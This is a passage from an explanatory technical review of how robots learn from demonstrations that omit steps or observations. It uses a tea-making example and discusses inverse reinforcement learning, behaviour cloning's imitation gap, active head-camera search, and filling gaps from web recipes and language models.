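Only the product of *r* and *p* appears here, so the recordings can't separate them. If 10% of recordings show the step, all of these explanations fit equally well:

| Recording rate | People really do the step | Estimated value | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | −1.2 | Skip it |
| 50% | 20% | −0.4 | Skip it |
| 20% | 50% | 1.0 | Either |
| 15% | 67% | 1.7 | Do it |
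| 10.5% | 95% | 3.9 | Do it |

A method that ignores the recording rate in effect uses the first row. More recordings of the same kind then narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. If the step appears in 2 of 20 recordings, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the value runs from −2.7 to 0.3. If it appears in 200 of 2,000, the interval runs from −1.3 to −1.1. Both intervals exclude the correct value of 3.9.

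The recordings are still useful because they show that people do the step at least 10% of the time. In this example, the learner also doesn't need the exact recording rate, only whether it is above or below 20%. A second camera aimed at the hob for a few sessions might be enough to determine that.

Without such a check, the answer depends on the prior. Suppose the learner starts by treating every recording rate and every true rate as equally likely. If the step appears in 10% of recordings, then even with unlimited recordings the learner would assign a 30% probability to people doing the step more than half the time. This is more cautious than confidently inferring −1.2.

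### Missing observations

Sometimes a recording includes every action but leaves out something the demonstrator knew. In the first example, a flatmate had already turned off the gas, and the tea-maker could see that the ring was out. If the recording doesn't include the state of the ring, the tea-maker seems to have ignored a lit one.

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of gap, mainly with medical records in mind. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard method may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors make the wrong choice a quarter of the time. Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors are close to optimal, and calculate the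 smallest amount of hidden information that would make their choices look right.

Their method has two phases. The first fits one reward function to all the episodes, where an episode might be one patient's stay in hospital. The second freezes that function and gives each episode its own adjustments:

reward = shared reward + Σ (closeness to centre *k*) × (adjustment for centre *k* and this action)

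Each centre marks a region of recorded situations, and an adjustment raises or lowers the reward for one action near it. The method penalises large adjustments, which discourages their use where the shared reward already explains what the expert did. The measure of missing information is the sum of the adjustments' absolute sizes, averaged over episodes.

Benac and colleagues tested this on three navigation tasks, a simulator of brain tumour treatment, and records of intensive care patients with low blood pressure. In the navigation tasks, the expert received an instruction about which way to go at a fork, while the learner saw only the expert's position. The tumour simulator involved 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy. In intensive care, clinicians chose each hour between no treatment, a drug that raises blood pressure, fluids, or both. The researchers hid some of the recorded variables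 in both medical tasks.

| Task | What the learner could see | Actions matched by standard method | With adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fork, one hidden instruction | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Two forks, one hidden instruction | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Two forks, two hidden instructions | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Tumour | All but the weakest predictor | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
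| Tumour | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Tumour | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation percentages cover only decisions at the forks, because the standard method already matched nearly all the others. Within each task, the adjustments were larger when more relevant information was missing. Adding a second fork did not change their size if the same instruction determined the choice at both, but adding a second instruction more than doubled it. In intensive care, hiding or showing the weak predictors hardly changed the size.

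These sizes are better evidence for the method than the high percentages. For each intensive care stay, the method fitted 120 adjustments (30 centres times four actions) to the same recorded actions it then had to match. Benac and colleagues compare their figure of about 90% with 50–60% for earlier methods on the task, but this isn't a like-for-like test of prediction. Nobody can tell what the remaining 5.63 represents when the learner sees every recorded variable, either. It could reflect a doctor's observations at the bedside, disagreement between doctors, or mistakes. The method assumes that the last two don't occur.

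The method also needs a complete record of actions, so it doesn't solve the problem of the unrecorded gas knob. It measures the inconsistency that arises when missing observations make people seem to act differently in the same situation, but missing actions can make people look perfectly consistent. If no recording shows anyone glancing at the flame, a shared reward that gives glancing no value fits every recording, and the adjustments can stay at zero. If 2 of 20 recordings show someone turning off the gas, the method would probably treat those two occasions as exceptions, and the shared reward would still favour skipping the step.

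A recording can still contain a clue to a missing action if the action changes something visible. For example, if a lit stove ring goes out and the recording shows nobody touching the knob, somebody probably turned it off out of view. Glancing at the flame changes nothing visible, so a recording that misses the glance contains no clue that it happened.

### Forgetting and not caring

Even if a camera records every step people take, the footage can't show whether they leave the gas on because they forget to turn it off or because they don't mind leaving it on. The calculation is the same as before, except that the probability of remembering the step replaces the recording rate.

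Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is much more general. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the person's wants into actions and includes their biases and lapses of memory. The learner sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

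For people who leave the gas on, a learner could propose any of these explanations:

- They don't mind the gas being on, and they act sensibly.
- They want it off, but forget once the tea is ready.
- They want it off, and always do the opposite of what they want.

Each explanation can predict exactly the same actions, so a second camera doesn't help tell them apart. Watching the same people in other kitchens doesn't necessarily help either, because a planner can be defined to produce whatever they do there.

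Armstrong and Mindermann found that telling the learner to prefer simple explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones like the third. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. One very short program gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for anything else, then has the planner take the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to a program's length, so a person's real wishes and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

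They also argue that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify when people make mistakes and how badly. This part is a conjecture, supported by evidence about the variety of human biases and by the failure of earlier attempts to find a simple formula. The results about short programs also depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

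Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, and that it can't get these from behaviour alone. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. One such assumption for the robot would be that hardly anyone wants a lit stove ring in an empty kitchen.

### Tasks with known rewards

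Another way to supply an assumption is to give the learner some tasks in which it already knows what the person wants, so that it can study the person's mistakes and allow for them in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner that knows people underestimate how long things take can attribute the student's behavior to that bias instead of inferring a preference for losing sleep.

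The researchers simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others were too confident or not confident enough. Half also chose their actions with random noise. For each kind, the learner received 8,000 demonstrations. In one version, it was also given the reward functions for 7,000 of them, trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, and then inferred the other 1,000. In another version, it was given no reward functions and started with a network trained to plan well, on the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal.

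The researchers scored each inferred reward function by how much true reward an agent could earn by following it. The averages across all the demonstrators were:

| What the learner assumed | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Known rewards on most tasks | 89.5% |
| No known rewards, but the demonstrator is close to optimal | 86.4% |
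| Neither | 2.6% |

The last row comes close to showing Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. With no known rewards and no assumption that the demonstrator was competent, the learner gained almost nothing from 8,000 demonstrations.

Shah and colleagues describe their findings as mixed because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. With an optimal demonstrator, which is close to what the exact planner assumes, that planner recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, against 86.9% for the network with known rewards. Across all 12 demonstrators, however, the exact planner averaged only 71.9%, and it fell to 8.7% on two of the noisy ones, according to the paper's appendix. Learning people's mistakes therefore looks more worthwhile than the researchers' summary suggests, at least on these grids. They didn't test it with real people, and a household is unlikely to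 provide 7,000 tasks with known rewards.

The same approach could estimate a recording rate. Suppose the learner is given that turning off the iron is worth 3.9 to the owner and costs 1, which implies that the owner does it 95% of the time. If only 10% of the recordings show it, the recording rate is about 10.5%. Applying that rate to the gas gives the right value for turning off the gas. But this works only if the camera misses both steps equally often. If the camera has a better view of the ironing board and records half of the times the owner turns off the iron, the learner will infer a recording rate of 50%, estimate the value of turning off the gas at −0.4, and skip that step.

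### What people leave behind

A robot that arrives after the tea is made can see whether the gas is off. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, proposed learning people's preferences from this kind of evidence. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is still intact after she has walked around the room for some time. Most careless routes would have broken it, so the robot can infer that she cares about it.

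Their algorithm considers the sequences of actions that could have led to the present state. For each candidate reward function, it adds up the probability that a person with those preferences would have followed one of those sequences:

P(present state | reward) = Σ P(sequence | reward), summed over all sequences that end in the present state

The method chooses the reward function that makes the present state most likely, taking into account a prior over reward functions, then combines it with the reward for the robot's assigned task.

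In one of their tests, a toy train stopped after ten time steps unless someone gave it a new battery, but the robot's specified reward was only for standing at the purple door. The robot saw that one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. It inferred that Alice wanted to keep the train running, and delivered the other battery when the train needed it. Two other methods, which penalise changes to the surroundings, let the train stop because they penalised using a battery.

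For the gas, evidence of this kind doesn't depend on how often the camera records the step. If the robot finds the ring off after 19 of 20 tea-makings, it can estimate that people turn the gas off 95% of the time, even if the camera recorded only two of those occasions. The evidence doesn't correct for forgetting, because the robot finds the ring still on when people forget to turn it off.

The robot also has to know that the gas was lit. In another of the researchers' tests, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so the robot could infer nothing about her wishes from the intact vase, and broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered that she might have passed the vase, and avoided breaking it. Similarly, a cold ring isn't evidence that the owner wants the gas off if everyone in the kitchen uses an electric kettle, or if an automatic valve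 would have shut the gas off anyway.

The method also requires a rough estimate of how long people have been at work. If the assumed period was too short, Alice's preferences remained uncertain. If it was too long, the robot still learned what to avoid but undervalued chores. For example, two apples in a basket after 100 time steps suggest that Alice wasn't very interested in apples.

Shah and colleagues gave their algorithm hand-written features and complete knowledge of how each small world worked, and they call these assumptions unrealistic. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced much of this with learned models and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. However, a state contains no evidence of an action that left it unchanged. A ring that is off shows that someone turned the knob, but nothing in the kitchen shows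 whether anyone checked the flame while the water was heating.

### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a small mistake in the model causes only a small mistake in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a hopeful answer with one serious exception. They prove that a tiny change to the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, but their proof alters the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they prove that

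expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/κ) × error in the model

where κ is a positive constant and the error in the model is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Improving the model then lowers the ceiling on the error.

Their experiments are consistent with this. They simulated several biases on grids and in a spacecraft-landing game, then recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the learner's model got closer to how these people played.

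The guarantee also requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be concave in the reward parameters. A low recording rate *r* violates this condition. However much people value turning off the gas, the chance that the step is missing from a recording never falls below 1 − *r*, so the log-probability of a missing step levels off as that value rises and is no longer concave. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this kind of omission.

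Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. Their 2022 paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, works out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferences fail. Their 2024 paper adds a measure of the distance between reward functions, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when both functions rank all policies in the same order. They prove that the Boltzmann model can't guarantee a small distance between the inferred reward and the true one, even if the observed behaviour differs only slightly from what the model predicts. The guarantee also fails if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much people discount later rewards or what their actions lead to. In those two cases, the learner can't rule out a distance of 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

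Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams measure error. Hong and colleagues compare the parameters of the reward function, but Skalse and Abate object that a small difference in parameters can reverse a decision. If a step carries a penalty of 1, it is worth doing for a reward of 1.1 but not for 0.9. However, Skalse and Abate's results cover the worst case over a very wide range of reward functions, so they show that no guarantee exists but don't show that large errors are typical. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the range might avoid some of the problem.

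*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an incorrect reward matters less if the learner uses it only to imitate someone, as long as the imitation improves. For the gas, what matters is whether the error is large enough to change what the robot does. If people really turn it off 95% of the time, the example gives:

| Recording rate | Recordings that show the step | Estimated value | Best policy |
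|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 3.9 | Do it |
| 90% | 86% | 2.8 | Do it |
| 70% | 67% | 1.7 | Do it |
| 50% | 48% | 0.9 | Skip it |
| 10.5% | 10% | −1.2 | Skip it |

The robot still turns off the gas as long as the recording rate stays above about 53%. It would start skipping a step that people do only 60% of the time sooner, once the camera missed more than one occurrence in six. If the camera can't record a step at all, as with the glance at the flame, the robot will learn to skip it even if people always do it.

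## Robot policies copied from demonstrations that leave out looking

Behaviour cloning copies actions without inferring a reward, so it can't wrongly infer that a missing step wasn't worth the effort. But if the demonstrator chose an action after looking at something the recording doesn't show, the policy learns to take that action without first getting the information that justified it.

### A block outside the robot's view

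The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team measured this effect on a real robot in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), published in November. The robot had to pick up a block and place it elsewhere, using whichever hand was nearer. At the start, the block was outside the robot's view. Operators controlled the robot remotely to record demonstrations under three protocols:

- **Line of sight:** The operator stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it straight away.
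- **Robot's view, position known:** The operator's view matched the robot's, so it didn't show the block at first. The operator already knew where the block was and reached straight away.
- **Robot's view, with search:** The operator made the robot lean over to look, found the block and then chose a hand.

The team used these demonstrations to fine-tune π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, and ran 30 trials for each protocol.

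| Protocol | Correct hand | Block picked up and placed |
|---|---|---|
| Line of sight | 50% | 33% |
| Robot's view, position known | 53% | 40% |
| Robot's view, with search | 100% | 60% |

The first two policies did no better than choosing a hand at random, which would be right 50% of the time. With search, the robot chose correctly in all 30 trials, a 47-point improvement over the second protocol (95% confidence interval 27 to 64 points).

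Demonstrations from the first two protocols leave out looking for different reasons. An operator in the room looks at the block, but the robot's camera doesn't record that look. An operator who already knows the block's position doesn't need to look, just as the tea-maker didn't need to turn off the gas after a flatmate had done it. Giving the operator the robot's view therefore wasn't enough to make the demonstrations include looking.

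Searching fixed the robot's choice of hand but probably did not improve its grasp of the block. The robot succeeded in 18 of 30 trials with search and 12 of 30 under the second protocol, a difference that could be due to chance. The second policy also chose the correct hand in only 16 trials. If all 12 of its successes came from those trials, it succeeded in 75% of them, compared with 60% for the policy that searched.

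The team tested one task of this kind with one policy model, and acknowledges that some of the paper's experiments used a single training run. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, because Maniformer, a unit of the Shanghai robotics company AgiBot, offers robot data services and data-collection hardware, including head-mounted devices, according to Yicai Global's *AgiBot Unit Maniformer Debuts Data Platform to Address Embodied AI Training Bottleneck*. Still, earlier theory predicts the coin-toss result.

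### How an informed choice becomes a guess

Suppose the block is on the left and the operator reaches left. The recording pairs that action with an opening image that doesn't show the block. In the next demonstration, the opening image is the same, but the block is on the right and the operator reaches right. If the two positions are equally common, the policy that best fits the data reaches left half the time and right half the time. It doesn't learn to lean over and look first, because no operator did so in the demonstrations.

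Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between teacher and student the "imitation gap". They prove that, with ideal training,

copied policy at observation *o* = average of the teacher's policy over all situations that look like *o* to the student

The average gives more weight to situations that occur more often in training. If the block were on the right in 80% of demonstrations, the policy would learn that frequency too, and a robot that always used its right hand would be correct 80% of the time.

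The Maniformer team claims that a missing signal "cannot be compensated by more data". Its experiment compared kinds of demonstration rather than amounts, so it doesn't test this directly. But the formula supports the claim for demonstrations of the same kind, because adding more of them only makes the estimate of the average more accurate. A larger neural network doesn't help either. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) makes this point about systems that learn which measurement to take next from a better-informed teacher. The ambiguity of the student's observations limits how closely it can match the teacher, whatever its design. *RAIL* (2026) adds that even small errors at single steps can lead to a large loss over a long task, because they take the student into situations the teacher never demonstrated.

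In one of Weihs and colleagues' examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it, but the student sees only nearby squares. The student therefore copies the average of "always left" and "always right", and steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. If the goal is ten squares away and the student can see one square ahead, it takes an average of 91 steps. Walking to one end and turning back if the goal isn't there would take an average of 19. The teacher takes ten steps and never demonstrates a search, because it can already see the goal.

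### A check in one demonstration out of ten

In some datasets, only a few demonstrations include looking. Suppose a company has 100 recordings of operators making tea with a robot. In ten of them, the operator tilts the robot's head camera by 40 degrees to check that the cup is clean before pouring, while in the other 90 the operator pours without checking. The recordings are identical until the operator either tilts the camera or starts to pour.

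If the policy checks with probability *q*, the likelihood of these choices is

q¹⁰(1 − q)⁹⁰

which is highest when *q* = 10/100 = 0.1. What the robot does next depends on how the policy turns this probability into an action:

| How the policy chooses | What the robot does before pouring |
|---|---|
| Samples an action according to its probability | Checks the cup about 10% of the time |
| Takes the most likely action | Never checks |
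| Predicts the average camera angle | Tilts the camera 4 degrees every time, too little to see into the cup |

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* describes the same difference between averaging and sampling for robots whose joint sensors give different readings. When identical images are paired with conflicting joint angles, a policy trained to minimise squared error predicts the mean, while one that can represent several possible actions may generate either angle.

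Collecting 10,000 recordings with the same mixture changes none of these results. The wrong policy can also score higher on standard accuracy tests. On new recordings with the same mixture, a policy that never checks matches the operator 90% of the time, while one that samples, checking 10% of the time, matches only 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of the time.

The calculation also applies to adding a few searches to an old dataset. Suppose 10% of the block demonstrations include a search, and the robot always picks the correct hand after searching. A policy that samples its actions would choose correctly 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reaching 90% accuracy would require searches in 80% of the demonstrations. A policy that takes the most likely action would stay at 50% until searches made up more than a third of the data, because the other demonstrations are split between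 reaching left and reaching right.

In another experiment, the Maniformer team trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, with pauses and detours in 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% of them. The average distance the robot's wrists travelled rose steadily with the share of detours, from 0.94 to 1.13 metres, and the policies kept about 90% of the extra distance in the demonstrations. This is consistent with a policy that copies actions in proportion to how often they appear, but the same averages could come from full detours on some attempts or smaller ones on every attempt.

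### Missing cues and misleading cues

Researchers had noticed a related failure in driving before they described the imitation gap. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the light can predict the driver's braking very accurately from it. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A policy trained with the dashboard covered drives well.

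They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Policies given the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than policies without them, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* cites this work when it discusses operators who see more than the robot does, but that is a different problem. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by asking an expert about situations where the candidate policies disagree, or by running the policies and comparing their scores. This can stop the car policy from relying on the brake light, which is a misleading cue, but it can't give the block policy the block's location, which is missing from its inputs.

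A policy that lacks information the operator used may also learn to rely on incidental cues. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands beside a bowl during training, so a robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl. Similarly, if operators choose which hand to use after seeing a block that the camera does not capture, a policy could learn to rely on any visible object that happened to be near the block.

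*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies cues that are missing at first but become available as the learner acts. In the paper's simplest example, one of five levers is correct. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but it gets noisy feedback after each pull, so it could find the correct lever by trying them all.

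Behaviour cloning can fail at this even with a record of every pull and its feedback. In the demonstrations, the expert's last pull is excellent evidence of which lever is correct. When the learner runs on its own, it treats its own random first pull as equally good evidence. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is accurate 70% of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random and the feedback is negative. It then compares that lever with any other:

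(0.9 / 0.025) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 15

The first fraction comes from the pull and the second from the feedback. Although the feedback was negative, the learner rates the lever it pulled as 15 times as likely to be correct as any other. Without the first fraction, the ratio would be 0.43, and the learner would correctly favour the other levers. In the failing cases, Swamy and colleagues' learner was still pulling its first lever after 2,000 steps and was right only a fifth of the time.

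A robot with a memory could make the same mistake in the block task. If it reached left at random, it could treat that movement as evidence that the block was on the left and keep reaching. Sometimes no strategy can recover the missing information. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm that uses a causal diagram to decide whether imitation is possible. Its example is a driver who hears car horns that the video data don't record.

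### Putting the search into the recording

The Maniformer result suggests that the operator has to need to search during a demonstration, and that the data have to include the search. *Vision in Action* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to meet both requirements. The robot has a camera on a six-jointed arm that serves as its neck. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset that shows only what this camera has captured, and has to move the robot's head to see anything else. The system records those head movements, and the policy learns to reproduce them along with the hand movements.

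One task was to find an object in a bag, and another was to take a cup from a shelf and place it on a hidden saucer. The researchers recorded each demonstration from several cameras, then trained policies on different combinations of views. The policy with the moving head camera beat one with fixed chest and wrist cameras by 45% in success rate. Both policies learned from the same demonstrations, so better operators can't explain the difference. However, only one of the robots could move its camera, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning to search from that of having a better view.

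Adding wrist cameras to the moving head camera lowered success by an average of 18.33%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the head camera supplied all the information needed, since the operator used no other view. The extra views may also have given the policy more chances to pick up misleading cues, as in the driving example.

Other systems record people's head movements without requiring them to operate a robot. *ActiveUMI* (2025) records the position and angle of a person's headset so a robot can learn to move its head the same way. *EgoReveal* (Kurihara, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) trains separate policies for moving the camera and handling the object, and reports that this works more reliably than using fixed cameras when the object is partly hidden at the start.

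In *HALOMI* (2026), a humanoid robot moved a towel to a basket in 80% of attempts with learned head movements, but in only 10% with its head fixed. With its head fixed, it often grasped the towel but then failed to find the basket. The drop probably exaggerates the value of searching, because fixing the head also disrupted the head and hand coordination that the policy had learned. In another task, which the robot could do from a fixed view, fixing the head still cut success from 85% to 20%.

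Recordings of head movements still miss some looks, because a tea-maker can glance at the flame by moving only their eyes. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of human gaze in training to discourage a policy from relying on irrelevant parts of an image. That may help a robot attend to the flame if the camera already shows it, but it doesn't teach the robot to turn the camera towards the hob.

Withholding information from the demonstrator is another way to bring searching into the data. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, had people demonstrate maze games while seeing only their immediate surroundings, and control a robot inserting pegs with the shape of the hole hidden. These demonstrators explored more, and policies trained on their demonstrations did better on new tasks than policies trained on those of fully informed experts. In the researchers'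 theoretical bound, the part of the error due to new tasks grows with

√(I/m)

where *I* is how much the demonstrator knows about the particular task and *m* is the number of tasks demonstrated. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves this term, as does cutting the information to a quarter.

This doesn't contradict the claim that more data can't compensate for a missing signal, because the learner in this study saw the whole maze, and the theory assumes that it can match the demonstrator. More tasks help a learner make better use of the cues in its observations but don't add missing ones.

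When the teacher is a computer program, developers can change its behaviour instead. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) uses a grid where the teacher sees all eight neighbouring squares and the student sees only the three in front. The teacher's fastest route involves no turning, but the student can't follow it safely without turning to look for obstacles, so the teacher has to make turns it doesn't need. *Racing the Clock* (2026) compares a teacher that has an object's location with one that searches room by room.

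A company could still remove searching movements from demonstrations when it cleans its data. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends judging demonstrations partly by how direct and quick they are, because policies copy unnecessary detours. It also recommends keeping movements that gather information, but a filter based only on path length or duration can't distinguish leaning over to look from a clumsy detour.

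### Correcting the learner as it acts

Demonstrations show few of the situations that follow a learner's mistakes. In a method called DAgger, the learner attempts the task, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the answers are added to the training data. Swamy and colleagues prove that with this kind of training, a learner can eventually match the expert's average performance if it can recover from early mistakes and its observations come to reveal the hidden fact.

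The experiments used simulated running robots. The expert knew the target speed, but in one task the learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Behaviour cloning performed worse when given the last five time steps. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and with enough time it predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it.

Corrections don't necessarily teach the robot to look first. An operator who can see the block will still give "reach left" as the correction for the opening image on some days and "reach right" on others. The robot may learn to change hands once the block comes into view, but it will learn to lean over only if the operator gives that as the correction. Some mistakes in a kitchen are also hard to undo, such as pouring tea into a dirty cup.

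A policy can learn from rewards to search in a way that no expert demonstrates. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with four doors. One opens with a fixed code and is worth 1 point. Of the other three, one is worth 2 points and two lose 2 points, and their order changes each time. A teacher who knows the order always opens the 2-point door. A student that copies the teacher without knowing the order picks one of the three at random and averages −0.67 points. It never sees anyone enter the code, though doing so would reliably earn 1 point.

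Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, estimates whether the student can reproduce the teacher's choice from what the student sees. If so, the student imitates the teacher, and if not, it relies more on trial and error. On the door task, ADVISOR scored 1, trial and error alone scored 0, and methods that only imitated, including DAgger, scored −0.59.

ADVISOR's advantage was smaller in more realistic simulations of homes. When the task was to find an object, it learned faster than imitation alone or rewards alone, but by the end of training it succeeded in 29.9% of attempts, compared with 13.6% for imitation and 31.6% for rewards. Like other methods that rely on trial and error, it needs a reward that depends on the missing step, so a reward for making tea wouldn't teach a robot to check for a clean cup.

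### Remembering what the robot saw

A robot may need to act on something that has left the camera's view, so the Maniformer team recommends keeping the image history that a decision depends on. That history helps only if the robot has already looked, and in the first two block protocols, the images from before the operator chose a hand contained no useful information.

Memory also gives a policy access to its own past actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes policies that learn to repeat the previous action because demonstrators usually continue what they are doing. The paper's method is meant to prevent this using recordings alone. Swamy and colleagues argue that such methods lack strong guarantees because a learner must interact with its surroundings to find out where its own mistakes lead. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust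 Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) combines a memory of past observations with training on situations the robot reaches itself.

Some tasks need little memory. Xiong and colleagues' policy receives only the current image and the current positions of the robot's neck, arms and grippers, which can be enough if the robot keeps a cup in view while reaching for it. But a robot that checks the flame and then turns to the sink can no longer see the hob. Without a memory or some other record, it can't tell whether it has already checked the flame.

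## Filling the gap with language models or by asking the person

When every recording leaves out the same step, the robot has to learn that step from another source, because more recordings of the same kind won't supply it. The robot can use text that other people have written about similar tasks, which doesn't require interrupting anyone, or it can ask the person who gave the instructions. Asking takes that person's time, and the robot first has to detect that something is missing.

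### Recipes from the web

In *Understanding and Executing Instructions for Everyday Manipulation Tasks* (2010), Tenorth, Nyga and Beetz proposed taking robot plans from how-to websites. At the time, eHow had more than 250,000 sets of instructions and wikiHow had about 45,000. The researchers knew that the people who wrote the instructions relied on readers' common sense and could leave out details and even whole steps.

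Their program turned each sentence into a formal action and checked it against a list of the details that action needs. Putting something somewhere needs an object and a place, so the program could tell when the place was missing. It could then look for the place in a map of the kitchen or in records of earlier actions. If a page gave a cup's place only as "in front of the chair", the program could use those records to work out that tableware in that part of the room goes on the table.

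Tenorth and colleagues left missing steps to a later stage, which would run the plan in simulation, compare what happened with a list of known faults, and repair the plan. For example, if the robot hit a chair while setting the table, the repaired plan would have it move the chair first and put it back afterwards. This finds a missing step only if leaving it out causes a fault on the list, so a gas ring left burning in an empty kitchen would be caught only if someone had listed it. A final stage would make the plan faster, and one of the paper's examples is leaving the cupboard doors open while setting the table. If the web page doesn't mention closing them, nothing in the plan would make the robot close them at the end.

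The program correctly converted 65% of the 88 instructions used to develop it and 48% of 64 new ones. When Tenorth and colleagues corrected the grammatical analysis by hand, these figures rose to 80% and 56%. They counted an instruction as correct if all its relevant information appeared in the formal version, so a page that omitted a step could still score 100%. The robot could not yet carry out the plans. They also left safety to later stages, and expected the robot to still need a separate safety controller.

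### Adding what usually goes together

Eight years later, Nyga, Roy and colleagues, in *Grounding Robot Plans from Natural Language Instructions with Incomplete World Knowledge*, used statistics to fill in missing parts of a plan. Their program has a set of rules, such as "empty cartons go in the trash", each with a weight learned from text. It gives a possible state of affairs *x* the probability

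P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

where nᵢ(x) is the number of times rule *i* holds in *x*, wᵢ is its weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a rule has a weight of 2, each extra time it holds makes the state about seven times as likely.

In one demonstration, a person told the robot to prepare breakfast. It had no instructions for breakfast, so it asked what the person wanted, and the person asked for cereal and a fruit. The robot chose an apple from the table. It also added milk to the plan because the texts it used paired milk with cereal, and it opened the fridge to look for some.

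The robot could have served cereal and a fruit without the added milk. Honda's hand-written rules and Purdy and Riedl's program work backwards from a later action, so they are poor at restoring anything that no later action needs. A program that learns from texts what goes together doesn't have this limit. It could add turning off the gas to a plan for tea if its texts mention the two together often enough. Nyga and colleagues trained their program on 30 sets of cooking instructions and five short texts about where household objects usually are.

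They then tested it on 19 tasks from wikiHow, with 50 examples of each kind of gap.

| Gap | Correct plans | Correct plans from comparing word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| The kitchen has only a more specific version of an object in the instructions | 96% | 62% |
| An object is out of sight, and the robot has to work out where to look | 70% | 42% |
| The robot has no instructions for the task and has to ask | 48% | Not tested |

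For the last row, the researchers deleted the instructions for a task and then supplied them as the person's answer. Even with this full answer, the robot produced a correct plan less than half the time. The robot also asks only when it has no instructions for a task, so it would not ask about a tea recipe that leaves out the gas step.

### The most probable completion

Chen and colleagues replaced the weighted rules with a language model. Their robot works out that "pour me some water" means into the cup. They reasoned that people leave out information that is obvious to the listener, so the missing object should be the one that makes the most probable complete instruction. This applies Grice's second maxim in reverse, using what a speaker left out to infer what they took for granted.

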